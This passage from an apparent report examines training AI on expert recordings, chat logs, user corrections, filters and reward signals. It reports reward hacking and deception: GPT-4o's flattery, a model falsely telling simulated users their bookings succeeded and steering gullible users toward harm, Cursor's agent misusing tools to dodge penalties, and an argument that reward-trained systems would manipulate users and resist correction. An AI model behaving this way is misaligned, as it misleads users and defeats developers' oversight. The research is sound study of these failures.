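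One alternative is to compare a model's choices with what a profession later does. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how well AI agents anticipate the problems and methods that researchers choose in later papers. This is close to the standard an imitator is supposed to meet, and nobody has to judge which research is good. But a research community can choose badly, and a proposal that nobody pursued might have been valuable.

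*IdeaTaste* therefore added a blind review, in which experts judged proposals without knowing whether they came from a person or a model. The experts reviewed model proposals and human papers that didn't match the other side's choices, and rated the models' proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. So the proposals differed from the human papers in more than topic. But the experts were still predicting success, and Si and colleagues found that such predictions can mislead.

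The form of the question can affect how informative approval is. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of judging work that has no agreed right answer. Judges either scored the work against a rubric (a list of criteria) or said which of two pieces they preferred. Preferences matched the reference ranking much more closely, with an average correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.15 for rubrics, and took less than half the time. The same was true when AI models did the judging.

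This supports the BASALT organisers' decision to have people compare videos. It is also a reason to be careful with rubrics that break a vague aim into a list of points, since a judge may recognise good work without being able to list what makes it good. However, judges' preferences don't show their reasons.

Tests that keep only the cases on which experts agree leave out close calls, where an experienced person's judgement is most valuable. *TASTE* had to do this to get reliable answers. Most drafts that reach a magazine editor, for example, are probably neither hopeless nor obviously ready, so a model could agree with her on all the clear cases and still be no help with the rest.

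None of these studies trains a system on records of experts at work and then has other experts compare its results with those of a system trained without such records. BASALT comes closest, but its judges weren't professionals, and it didn't compare its agents with anything like a model trained only on finished houses.

Even that experiment could give the wrong answer if the judges had too little information. Suppose a magazine trains a system on its editor's decisions, and a panel of editors from other magazines compares the system's decisions with the editor's without knowing which are which. The editor would hold a draft about a company that has threatened to sue, while the system, which doesn't know about the threat, would publish it. If the panel sees only the draft, and the draft is good, it will probably side with the system. Hiring better editors wouldn't help, because they would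 also need to see the lawyer's email about the threat.

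## What do logs of people using AI reveal about what they want?

If an AI system suggested that the editor publish the article about the company that threatened to sue, she would type that the magazine can't and explain why. Interaction logs contain many corrections like this. These corrections include some of the context that recordings miss, because people have to supply it to get what they want.

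Training on written corrections can improve AI systems, though researchers disagree about how much. Training on clicks of approval is riskier. It probably contributed to ChatGPT flattering its users in 2025, and in simulations it has taught models to manipulate people.

### What the finished note leaves out

Suppose the editor asks a chatbot to write a note telling a writer that his draft isn't ready. The chatbot produces four friendly paragraphs, mostly praise. She replies that the note is too soft and should say that nobody in the piece disagrees with its main source. The second version includes this point, so she deletes a closing line about how excited she is to see the next draft and sends the note.

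When someone writes a note with a chatbot's help, the recipient sees only the finished note. The log also contains her vague first request, the version she rejected and her reason for rejecting it. If the chatbot works inside her email program, the log will also include any line she deleted from the draft. She may never have told anyone that she dislikes empty enthusiasm, or noticed it herself until she saw some in a draft.

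Two public collections each contain about a million real conversations between people and chatbots. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their conversations. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected conversations with 25 models from 210,000 internet addresses. Many people in LMSYS-Chat-1M were there to compare chatbots, so WildChat is closer to everyday use. A newer release of WildChat is much larger, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes of activity in the later data and used only conversations from before September 2024.

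*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, used a language model to sort WildChat users' messages. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 27% repeated a request with feedback, such as asking for more detail. About 5% repeated a request without adding anything, and just over 1% were praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages were repeated requests with feedback. These messages averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for opening requests. Many people seem to find it easier to say what is wrong with a response than to describe what they want in advance.

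Users' corrections respond to the system's own mistakes, and this kind of feedback was missing from the recordings of people at work. Checkhov's advice helped the Glasgow physicists because it also responded to mistakes they were making with their own apparatus. Developers can get users' corrections without hiring an expert, but the corrections become less useful as models change. WildChat's users were correcting chatbots from 2023 and 2024, and a newer model makes different mistakes.

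### The users who say nothing

Most conversations contain no correction. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied 100,000 WildChat conversations in English, nearly two-thirds of which consisted of a single request and reply. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures, which it found in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the conversation stops.

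An abandoned conversation is hard to interpret, because the user might have given up on the chatbot or might have got what they needed. The figures are also rough, because Claude made the final judgement from a list of signals that models had found in each conversation, without rereading the conversation itself. When Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests, failures were much rarer, but the great majority were still invisible.

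A lack of complaints in the logs is more misleading when users' aims are hard to define, because users often can't tell that an answer was bad. A programmer finds out when the code won't run, but a manager who asks for fair interview questions may use them for years without noticing that they favour people from a certain background, so the log will show no complaint.

Automatic methods also miss many of the complaints people do make. In *WildFeedback* (2024), a model found only 48% of the messages that human readers had marked as expressing dissatisfaction. The readers agreed with each other only moderately on which ones did.

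### Turning a conversation into training data

A developer could train on the editor's conversation in several ways. Jin and colleagues give a model the request, the rejected reply and the user's follow-up, and have it rewrite the reply. The rewrite and the original form a preference pair, which is two answers to the same request with a label saying which is better. Training then maximises

log σ(β × (gain for the better answer − gain for the worse answer))

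An answer's gain is how much its log probability has risen since training began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the training separates the two answers. After training on the editor's conversation, the model should be more likely to write a blunt note that mentions the missing critic, and less likely to write four paragraphs of praise.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the rewrite. They compare how likely the model is to produce each word of its original reply with and without the user's next message:

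score of a word = log p(word | request, next message) − log p(word | request)

In their example, someone asks a chatbot whether water is wet, yes or no, and it replies with a full sentence. The user complains that they wanted only yes or no. The extra words are less likely given that complaint, so they get negative scores and training discourages them. In the editor's case, suppose the word "wonderful" had a 20% chance of appearing at a particular point in the first note, and a 2% chance when the model is also given her reply that the note is too soft. Its score would be log(0.02 / 0.20), or about −2.3.

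The line she deleted gives the developer more to work with. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to use an edit:

- **Imitation.** The system learns to write the version she sent. This works badly if she was in a hurry and fixed only the worst line.
- **Preference.** The system learns that her version is better than the draft. This assumes less, since her version can be better without being good.
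- **Cost.** The system learns to write drafts that people change less. Deleting a cheerful closing line counts as a bigger change than deleting the word "not", even if the second reverses the meaning of the note.

In tests with simulated users, Misra and colleagues got better results when they trained one system in each way and then favoured whichever system's drafts needed the fewest edits.

The simplest signal is whether the user accepted a suggestion at all. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, trains its autocomplete system on these events as they arrive. Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

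0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The system therefore learns to make only suggestions that have at least a 25% chance of being accepted. Under this scheme, the editor's first note would earn −0.25 and her second would earn 0.75. The training signal would include nothing about softness or the missing critic.

Cursor's system handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company can release a new version and collect data on it within two hours. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions. That is an improvement, although acceptance doesn't show that the code was good.

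### Informative about users, noisy for training

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that feedback in conversations was informative about users but unreliable for training. They had GPT-4o-mini write better versions of replies that users had complained about, either with or without access to the complaint. Then they trained two small models on the results.

When the training data came from WildChat, access to the complaints raised Mistral-7B's score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, from 5.77 to 6.32. But it lowered the model's score on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex, from 51.7 to 31.8. The other model showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. If they are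 right, the complaints could still help with vague requests, which matter most here.

Some feedback also teaches the wrong lesson. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised chatbots for complying with harmful requests, and *WildReward* (2026) found that some complained when a chatbot was right to refuse.

Jin and colleagues at Meta got much better results, but only about a third of the improvement came from users' feedback. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and had OpenAI's o3 judge its replies against ChatGPT's original ones. They also gave the model a summary of each user's past preferences. It won 31.3% of comparisons before training, 47.3% after training on rewrites made without the users' feedback, and 54.9% after training on rewrites made with it.

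Even that result depended on filtering out low-quality examples. Without the filter, training on users' feedback added only 2.5 points. The filter relied on reward models, so both their criteria and the users' shaped the final model.

Kleine Buening and colleagues report gains without that kind of filtering. They trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. One, Qwen3-8B, improved on all five tests, though only by one to three percentage points. A smaller version gained 8 points on one test but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding.

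The strongest defence of users' feedback is that the usual tests can't detect its benefits. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers, such as swapping cause and effect, and had models try to repair them. Feedback explaining how to fix the error raised a strong model's success rate from 86% to 96% and a weak model's from 49% to 81%. Yet in real conversations where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that answer just 34% of the time for the strong model and 54% for the weak one.

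The automated judge compares two answers to the original request without access to the message in which the user explained what was wrong. Liu and colleagues also relied on automated judges, so they may have underestimated how useful users' feedback is.

The evidence from real conversations is weaker than the evidence from planted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues report that feedback raised the share of real problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the strong model and from 26% to 53% for the weak one. But a problem counted as fixed if another model classified the new answer as addressing the feedback, and an answer written using that feedback meets this standard much more easily. The model's classifications also agreed only weakly with a human's. Planted errors avoid these weaknesses because each has a known correction, but there is usually no known correction for an answer to a vague request.

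A correction can also apply only to the person who made it. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a chatbot shouldn't conclude that all pasta should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model pick out the feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question, and it kept only 48%. Jin and colleagues found that 5,000 WildChat users also differed in the style they preferred, with 36% preferring concise answers and 50% preferring long ones. The editor may want a blunt note only because this writer improves his drafts when pushed. She had no reason to tell the chatbot that, so a model trained on her log might learn to be blunt with writers who would give up if pushed.

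### When users liked the wrong model

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night to reduce the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

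OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. The post describes an update that added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The other changes included how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI didn't publish a test that separated the effects.

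Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they couldn't turn that feeling into a measurement. None of the testers explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. The automatic tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. OpenAI went with the test results over the testers' impressions, and later said that this was the wrong call.

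Christiano described this danger when he argued that training can teach a system to do whatever the rater would rate highly. Here the raters were the users, many of whom liked being flattered.

### Simulated users who reward lies

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had a small language model talk to simulated users, trained it to produce more of the replies that the users rated highly, and repeated this for several rounds.

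In one test, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the tool, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model reported an error. The model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

The researchers then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filter missed this because a helpful assistant might ask the same question.

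In another test, the model acted as a therapist. Most of the simulated users gave good ratings for sensible advice, but a few gullible ones gave good ratings when the model encouraged them to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A company that looked at average ratings would have seen only improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little or no change.

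Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments don't show how often this would happen with real people. The models were also small by today's standards. But real users sometimes give high ratings to things that harm them, and they usually can't see everything an AI system does. The GPT-4o episode suggests that a milder version of the problem can get past a large company's checks.

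### Wanting more and being glad of it

Even users who haven't been deceived can mislead a company, because people don't always choose what they would want on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party guest who keeps eating crisps. A kind host sees the empty bowl and refills it, but the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

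Their model describes someone looking through posts or videos one at a time. The user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and Kleinberg and colleagues count only the thoughtful self's benefit. Each item is worth v on average to the thoughtful self, who gives up W by not doing something else. After each item, there is a chance q that the thoughtful self still wants more. There is also a chance p that the item tempts the impulsive self to carry on regardless. If using the site is worthwhile overall, then on average

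number of items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first part covers the time when the thoughtful self is enjoying the site, and the second covers the time after that, when the user is wasting time but can't stop. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
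| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more tempting | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| More worthwhile | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows look identical to a company that records only how long people stay. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only how tempting its content is, the content that keeps people longest leaves them with no benefit. If the content becomes any more tempting, the user quits, so the company sees visit lengths rise steadily and then collapse. This happens even if the company cares only about its users' welfare. In other cases, longer visits do mean happier users, and a company can't tell which case it is in from the length of visits alone.

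The model is about social media, but the same thing could happen with a chatbot. A writer who asks whether his draft is ready may click thumbs-up when the answer is yes, and wish a month later that he had been told it wasn't. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help in the writer's case, because he will eventually find out what editors think of the draft, but it helps less when people never learn what a better answer would have been.

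### How much more do words convey than clicks?

All of these failures involve ratings or time spent, which reduce what a person wants to a number. A written correction preserves much more detail. When the editor writes that nobody in the piece disagrees with its main source, she states a standard she probably applies to every article. Many such corrections would describe her judgement far better than the same number of clicks.

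Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured part of this difference by giving models three levels of feedback on planted errors:

| Feedback | Strong model fixed the error | Weak model fixed the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Learning that something was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys, gave both models only about a third of the full benefit. A developer who saves the ratings but discards the messages therefore probably loses most of the useful information.

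Written feedback doesn't solve every problem with clicks. Users can't correct an error they haven't noticed, and the people with the imaginary bookings had no reason to complain until they reached the airport. People can also ask for things they will regret, as when a writer tells the chatbot to be more encouraging. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method is equivalent to maximising the satisfaction of whoever is using the system. It therefore gives the model much more detail about what that person wants than clicks do, but the model will learn to flatter them if that is what they want at that moment.

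### Logs of agents that act for people

The personal agents that companies launched in 2026 do things for their users as well as talk to them, so their logs also record actions and results. Developers can use these logs to check for some failures that users can't see. In the booking test, for example, the action log would show that the tool had failed. A developer could then penalise the model for claiming success, even if the user was happy.

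Cursor's coding agent, Composer, provides some evidence about training on logs like these. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company turns users' reactions into rewards and releases a new version of the agent as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the agent's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

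The agent also found two ways to cheat. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent used a tool incorrectly, so the agent learned to misuse tools deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Such questions are often appropriate when a request is vague, but the agent was asking them to avoid losing points, and it would have made fewer and fewer edits if Cursor hadn't changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get work done. That is plausible for code that has to run, but less so for tasks whose users can't judge the result.

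As agents take on longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect users to give feedback less often but on complete results, which should make it clearer. The feedback will also cover fewer of the choices made along the way. If the editor lets an agent write and send the notes to her writers, the log will contain every word the agent sent, but she will no longer delete the cheerful closing line before a note goes out. If she never reads the note, the log will show only that she didn't complain.

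## Where does measurement come back in when behaviour becomes training data?

Suppose the magazine records its editor before any AI agent takes over her work. The main attraction of copying her is that the recording doesn't need a score. But a developer still has to choose whom to record, decide which recordings to keep, and judge whether the trained system works well. Developers usually base each of these decisions on something they can measure.

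A rough measure does little harm when a developer uses it once to throw out bad recordings. It can do much more harm when it changes how people behave during the recording, or when a developer repeatedly trains a system to score well on it.

### Choosing whom to record

A developer who wants recordings of experts has to identify the experts first, and the information employers can provide for this is mostly performance figures. The customer-support company ranked its workers by speed, problems solved and customer ratings, so the AI assistant learned most from people who did well on those measures.

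An employer that uses figures like these to choose whom to record can choose the wrong people. *As workplace surveillance grows* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes Lannie Duong, a pharmacist who adjusted medication for patients with conditions such as diabetes and heart disease. She reviewed their histories and blood tests, and often worked through an interpreter. Her employer timed her calls and appointments, and asked in her performance reviews why she took so long. If the clinic recorded its fastest pharmacists to train an AI system, it would leave her out. Her long appointments may have helped her patients, or she may just have been slow, and appointment lengths alone can't show which.

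The choice of tasks matters too. *UI-Mate* warns that data production favours tasks that are easy to set up, so it yields many short tasks in a single application and few long workflows. A magazine could easily end up with hundreds of recordings of its editor fixing captions and very few of her deciding whether to run a story.

### Watching people changes what they do

People may stop working the way they normally do once recording starts. The best evidence comes from a factory in southern China that employed 14,000 people and was then the second-largest maker of mobile phones in the world. Managers there could see every assembly line across an open floor. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) describes how three Chinese-born students worked on the lines for a month. Only three managers knew who they were.

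The other workers taught the students faster ways to do their jobs, then told them to stop whenever a manager or customer came past. For example, the official way to attach bar-coded covers was to stick on the labels one at a time, but workers had found a way to apply them in batches, which one student thought was at least four times as fast. The rules also allowed only one worker at each station, so when someone important visited, the extra workers left the line and waited out of sight. Workers said hiding a better method took less effort than persuading managers to accept it.

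The factory's records had the same problem. One student noticed that the worker who filled in the line's output board wrote down 240 devices for every hour, apparently without checking the count.

Bernstein then hung curtains around two of the lines for five months. Each line had a day shift and a night shift, which gave four groups of workers to compare with 28 groups on ordinary lines. Before the curtains went up, the two lines averaged 216.0 working devices an hour and the others averaged 219.1. Afterwards, the curtained lines averaged 240.0 and the others 218.2. The curtained lines therefore gained 24.9 devices an hour relative to the rest, or about 11.5%. When Bernstein adjusted for differences between individual lines, the gain fell to about 15 to 17 devices an hour.

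The workers probably didn't improve just because they knew they were being studied, as sometimes happens. The night shift thought the curtains were there for the day shift, and its output rose even more. The workers gave about equal credit to being able to fix small problems on the spot, try out ideas before having to explain them, and avoid interruptions. Only two lines were behind curtains, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

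Managers could still track the hourly output of the curtained lines by computer, so the workers did better when managers could see their results but not their methods. But a recording made for AI training has to show the methods. A system trained on film of the open factory floor would have learned the slow official procedure that workers performed for visitors.

Office workers adapt to monitoring as well. Wells Fargo fired more than a dozen employees in May 2024 for simulating keyboard activity. They had probably used devices or software that imitate someone at work, according to ITPro's *Wells Fargo firing staff for using 'mouse jiggler' tools raises questions*. Hindustan Times' *How to Outsmart AI When It's Tracking Your Workday* advises readers to put every meeting in their calendars, so that tracking software doesn't count them as idle time, and to aim for an activity level of about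 80%. In a Software Finder survey of 1,003 American professionals, 63% of those at companies that monitor staff said monitoring made them more likely to fake activity. That figure is rough because it is self-reported, but anyone who trains an AI system on activity logs should expect some of the activity to be fake.

Monitoring can also be useful. *Effects of Transparent Performance Data on Employee Performance* (Li and Bernstein, 2022) reports an experiment at a service organisation that began showing employees their work group's daily performance figures, which previously only supervisors could see. Strictly nonproductive time fell by 11%. But a 2025 review of research on employee monitoring, described in Scientific American, found little sign that electronic surveillance improves performance.

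People who volunteer to demonstrate a task for strangers have less to hide than factory workers watched by their managers. The editor is somewhere in between. If her employer keeps the recording, she may avoid going back to the sixth paragraph a third time because it would make her look slow.

### Paying for accepted recordings

Developers also pay contractors to make recordings, and the terms of payment can encourage careless work. Suppose a developer pays $10 for each recording that passes a check. A contractor who takes 20 minutes over each task passes 95% of the time, and one who rushes through in 10 minutes passes 80% of the time. Their hourly earnings are:

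- careful: 3 × 0.95 × $10 = $28.50
- rushed: 6 × 0.80 × $10 = $48.00

Contractors who rush earn 68% more. The developer gets more accepted recordings per hour of work, but the recordings show people doing just enough to pass. Contractors may also avoid hard tasks, or rehearse a task until they can do it without hesitating. A rehearsed recording is easier to learn from when the task is finding a menu, but it leaves out how the person worked out what to do.

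Paying by the hour removes the incentive to rush, but it also pays people more for working slowly. Bernstein's factory workers earned a flat rate per shift and invented faster methods anyway, so developers may not need to pay by the piece to get good work.

### Deciding which attempts to keep

Most developers then discard failed attempts, as the *Work2Skill* researchers did with recordings that missed a step or ended in the wrong state. Some also measure how an attempt reached its result. *WebWatcher* (2025) describes a research agent trained only on attempts that reached the right answer. Its developers also had GPT-4o check the logic of each step, and they dropped any attempt that used a tool fewer than three times.

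The three-tool rule is meant to discourage shortcuts so that the agent learns to reason through several steps. Applied to recordings of people, it would also remove experts who see the answer at once. It would keep the recording of a beginner who reads a whole hopeless draft and looks up four facts before rejecting it, but remove that of an experienced editor who rejects the same draft after two pages.

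Developers may also cut a recording into steps and give each step a test. *UI-Mate* does this with demonstrations. Each subtask has a goal, a description of the actions and a completion criterion that the agent can check, and the agent moves on when the screen meets the criterion. "The spreadsheet is open" is a good test of whether someone has opened a spreadsheet. A test of whether someone has read a draft critically is much harder to write. An agent could meet the criterion "The end of the draft is on the screen" by scrolling down without noticing any of the draft's problems.

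### Letting an AI judge the work

People can't check hundreds of thousands of attempts, so developers increasingly have AI models do it. In one example, the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), a team at a Shanghai company describes three computer-use agents of different sizes. Their training data came from AI agents' attempts at tasks, but a developer could put recordings of people through the same process.

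NorthCUA's judge is itself an agent, which can search the record of an attempt and inspect the files and applications the attempt left behind. If the attempt was supposed to produce a PDF, the judge can check that the file exists, open it and compare it with the source document. It then reports separately on whether the task was completed, how well the agent being judged worked, how efficient that agent was, whether it caused side effects, and how certain the judge is.

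These reports and other checks decide what the models learn from at each stage:

| Training stage | Amount of data | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Broad imitation | More than 100,000 attempts | The AI judge's report |
| Imitation of long tasks | About 3,000 attempts | A program that checks the result, then a check of how the agent worked |
| Reinforcement learning | About 2,000 tasks | A program that scores each new attempt |

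Separate ratings let the team demand efficiency in examples of concise work and tolerate detours in examples that teach recovery from mistakes, which is better than deleting every retry. The first-stage training data also includes the judge's own inspections, so the models learn its standards directly as well as through the examples it selects.

The judge would still have trouble evaluating the editor's work. It could confirm that she returned the draft to the writer, but it might count her rereading as repetition.

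How far developers can trust AI judges depends on the task. *CUA-Universe* (2026) reports that people rechecked 480 attempts that its judge had accepted and found 475 complete successes, five partial successes and no failures. Of 480 attempts it had rejected, 25 were complete successes, 406 were partial successes and 49 were failures. So the judge let very little bad work through, and most of what it rejected was unfinished. When people leave work unfinished, it sometimes shows good judgement, as when an editor stops laying out a page because she has spotted a factual error.

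*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 AI judges on 1,019 attempts that people had labelled. The judges tended to pass failed attempts, especially when the agent had announced that it was finished. On the 284 hardest cases, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time, and the average was 52%. The human labellers had at first disagreed about most of these cases, so AI judges are least reliable where people also find it hard to tell.

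A judge can also favour attempts that show more effort. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) describes a judge that reads accounts of several attempts at a task and picks the best. Human reviewers put its accuracy at 92.8%. But in a few cases it rejected an attempt that had finished the task in a single step. It chose one that had clicked through many menus, and so had a fuller account, but had overwritten correct work.

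### How much can one filter change?

Suppose a developer has 10,000 recordings and keeps the 1,000 that score highest on some proxy. The proxy has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no relationship. If both follow a bell curve, then on average

gain in quality = correlation × gain in proxy

The top tenth of a bell curve averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean (a standard deviation is a measure of how spread out the values are). Keeping the recordings that score in the top tenth on the proxy therefore raises average true quality by about 0.88 standard deviations, which is a good result for a weak proxy. The average recording that the developer keeps is better than about 81% of the original collection.

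A filter also changes the mix of behaviour. Keeping a tenth of the recordings can make any behaviour at most ten times as common as before. If one recording in 1,000 shows a contractor faking a result, at most one in 100 will after filtering, even if the proxy loves fakes. The natural logarithm of this factor, log(1/0.1), is about 2.3. Statisticians use it to measure how far the new collection has moved from the old one, in units called nats. The figures for weaker and stronger filters are:

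| Share kept | Gain in proxy | Gain in true quality | Most a behaviour can multiply | Change in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.10 | 1.1 times | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 times | 0.69 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.88 | 10 times | 2.30 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 100 times | 4.61 |

The best case for filtering is that a system that learns from everything people do will copy their mistakes, their bad moods and their lack of effort on some days. Every collection also involves selection already, since a developer who records editors instead of passers-by has made a choice. If most of the demonstrations are good, discarding the tenth that score worst on a weak proxy for quality removes some of the bad ones and keeps nearly all the rest.

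One limit of this reassurance is that the calculation assumes the proxy rises with quality. If faster pharmacists give slightly worse care, with a correlation of −0.2 between speed and quality, a clinic that records only its fastest tenth lowers the average quality of its examples by about 0.35 standard deviations.

A filter can also remove a behaviour completely, even though it can't make one more than ten times as common. If the proxy penalises long pauses, the editor's doubts could disappear from the training data while average quality goes up. A developer who checked only the average would think the filter had worked.

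### Practising against the same score

Filtering the remaining recordings again with the same proxy is less informative. In the example, the proxy's correlation with quality is only about 0.23 among the 1,000 recordings left, because they all have high scores and differ mostly in ways the proxy misses. The second filter isn't harmful in itself, since quality still rises. Keeping the best tenth of the 1,000 is the same as keeping the best 1% to begin with.

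The danger comes when a system is trained to raise its score by producing new attempts. A filter can select only from what people have done, but reinforcement learning can discover behaviour that no one recorded. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and superficial polish, which are unrelated, and the spread in polish is about 1.7 times the spread in quality. The correlation between the score and quality is then 0.5. As the system trains, its attempts become more alike in quality, and it finds new kinds of polish. If the spread in quality halves and the spread in polish doubles, the correlation falls to 0.14, even though the score is still calculated in the same way. Something like this may have happened when training partly on users' ratings helped make GPT-4o overly flattering.

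NorthCUA's last training stage shows how closely reinforcement learning follows its score. The model attempts the same task several times, a program scores the results, and each attempt gets

advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / spread of the group's scores

Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In one example, the task was to hide the "Get Messages" button in an email program. Five of eight attempts succeeded and scored 1, while the other three scored 0. With an average score of 0.625, each success had an advantage of about 0.72 and each failure about −1.21. One of the failures had hidden the entire bar that contained the button. Training correctly discouraged this because somebody had written a scoring program that checked the setting for that particular button.

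But a neat success and a clumsy one both get 0.72. If all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The NorthCUA team therefore tried each task at least five times beforehand and kept only the tasks with mixed results. This saves a lot of computing, but a task can enter this stage only if its score already separates good attempts from bad ones.

Reinforcement learning raised the largest model's success rate from 85.9% to 88.6% on OSWorld-Verified and from 69.6% to 73.9% on a set of web tasks. On a benchmark of longer tasks, the middle-sized model's partial credit rose from 46.3% to 50.1%, but it still completed only 18.5% of the tasks. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on whether the user values partial progress or only finished tasks.

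Developers can limit the damage from a flawed score by stopping training early, or by penalising the model for moving too far from what it learned by imitation. They often measure that distance in nats as well. Both methods preserve more of the human behaviour, but the score improves less.

### Somebody has to write the reward

The archives of failed companies seem to give AI agents realistic work to practise on. SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, has handled nearly 100 deals for such archives in a year, according to Futurism. Anthropic has considered spending $1 billion in one year on practice environments of all kinds. Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells a simulated holding company for agents to work in, says developers need the "noise" of real workplaces to test their models accurately.

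An archive can give an AI agent the messy detail of real work to practise on, but it doesn't include a way to score the agent's decisions. Suppose a magazine goes out of business and a developer turns its emails, drafts and chat messages into a practice environment, where an agent reads a draft and decides what to do with it. The developer could reward the agent for making the same decision as the editor, but that would teach it her mistakes too, and her magazine failed. Rewarding it for the number of readers would favour sensational stories. If an AI judge scored the decision, the agent would learn to please the judge.

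An agent could at least search the archive before deciding, and find the lawyer's email. But it would learn to search only if the reward made searching worthwhile, so the developer would have to know that such facts mattered.

For tasks with clear results, developers have good ways to test a reward before using it. The NorthCUA team runs its scoring programs on prepared examples that should pass or fail. If a task is to approve some records and export a summary, a result with the right approvals but no summary should fail. If the program passes it, the team repairs the program. To test a reward for editorial judgement in the same way, a developer would need an editor to sort example drafts into those that were ready and those that weren't.

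### Should AI learn from consequences instead?

If measurement comes back in anyway, perhaps developers should measure the results of an AI system's actions in the world. David Silver and Richard Sutton argue for this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They think that a system trained on human data and human opinions can't go far beyond what people already understand. When an expert rates a cake recipe that nobody has baked, for example, the system learns what the expert expects to taste good. If people eat the cake and report whether they liked it, the system can discover recipes that the expert would have rejected.

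Silver and Sutton suggest combining many such signals under the user's guidance. A system helping someone get fitter might learn from their heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user's feedback would adjust how much each signal counts, so people could correct a badly chosen reward before it did serious damage.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that this leaves the hardest problem unsolved. He argues that a sufficiently capable system trained on such rewards would pursue high scores by any means that worked, including deceiving or manipulating the user. Adding the user's feedback doesn't fix this, since it gives the system another score to manipulate. People also can't count on correcting the reward later, because a system that expected the correction to lower its score would have a reason to prevent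 it.

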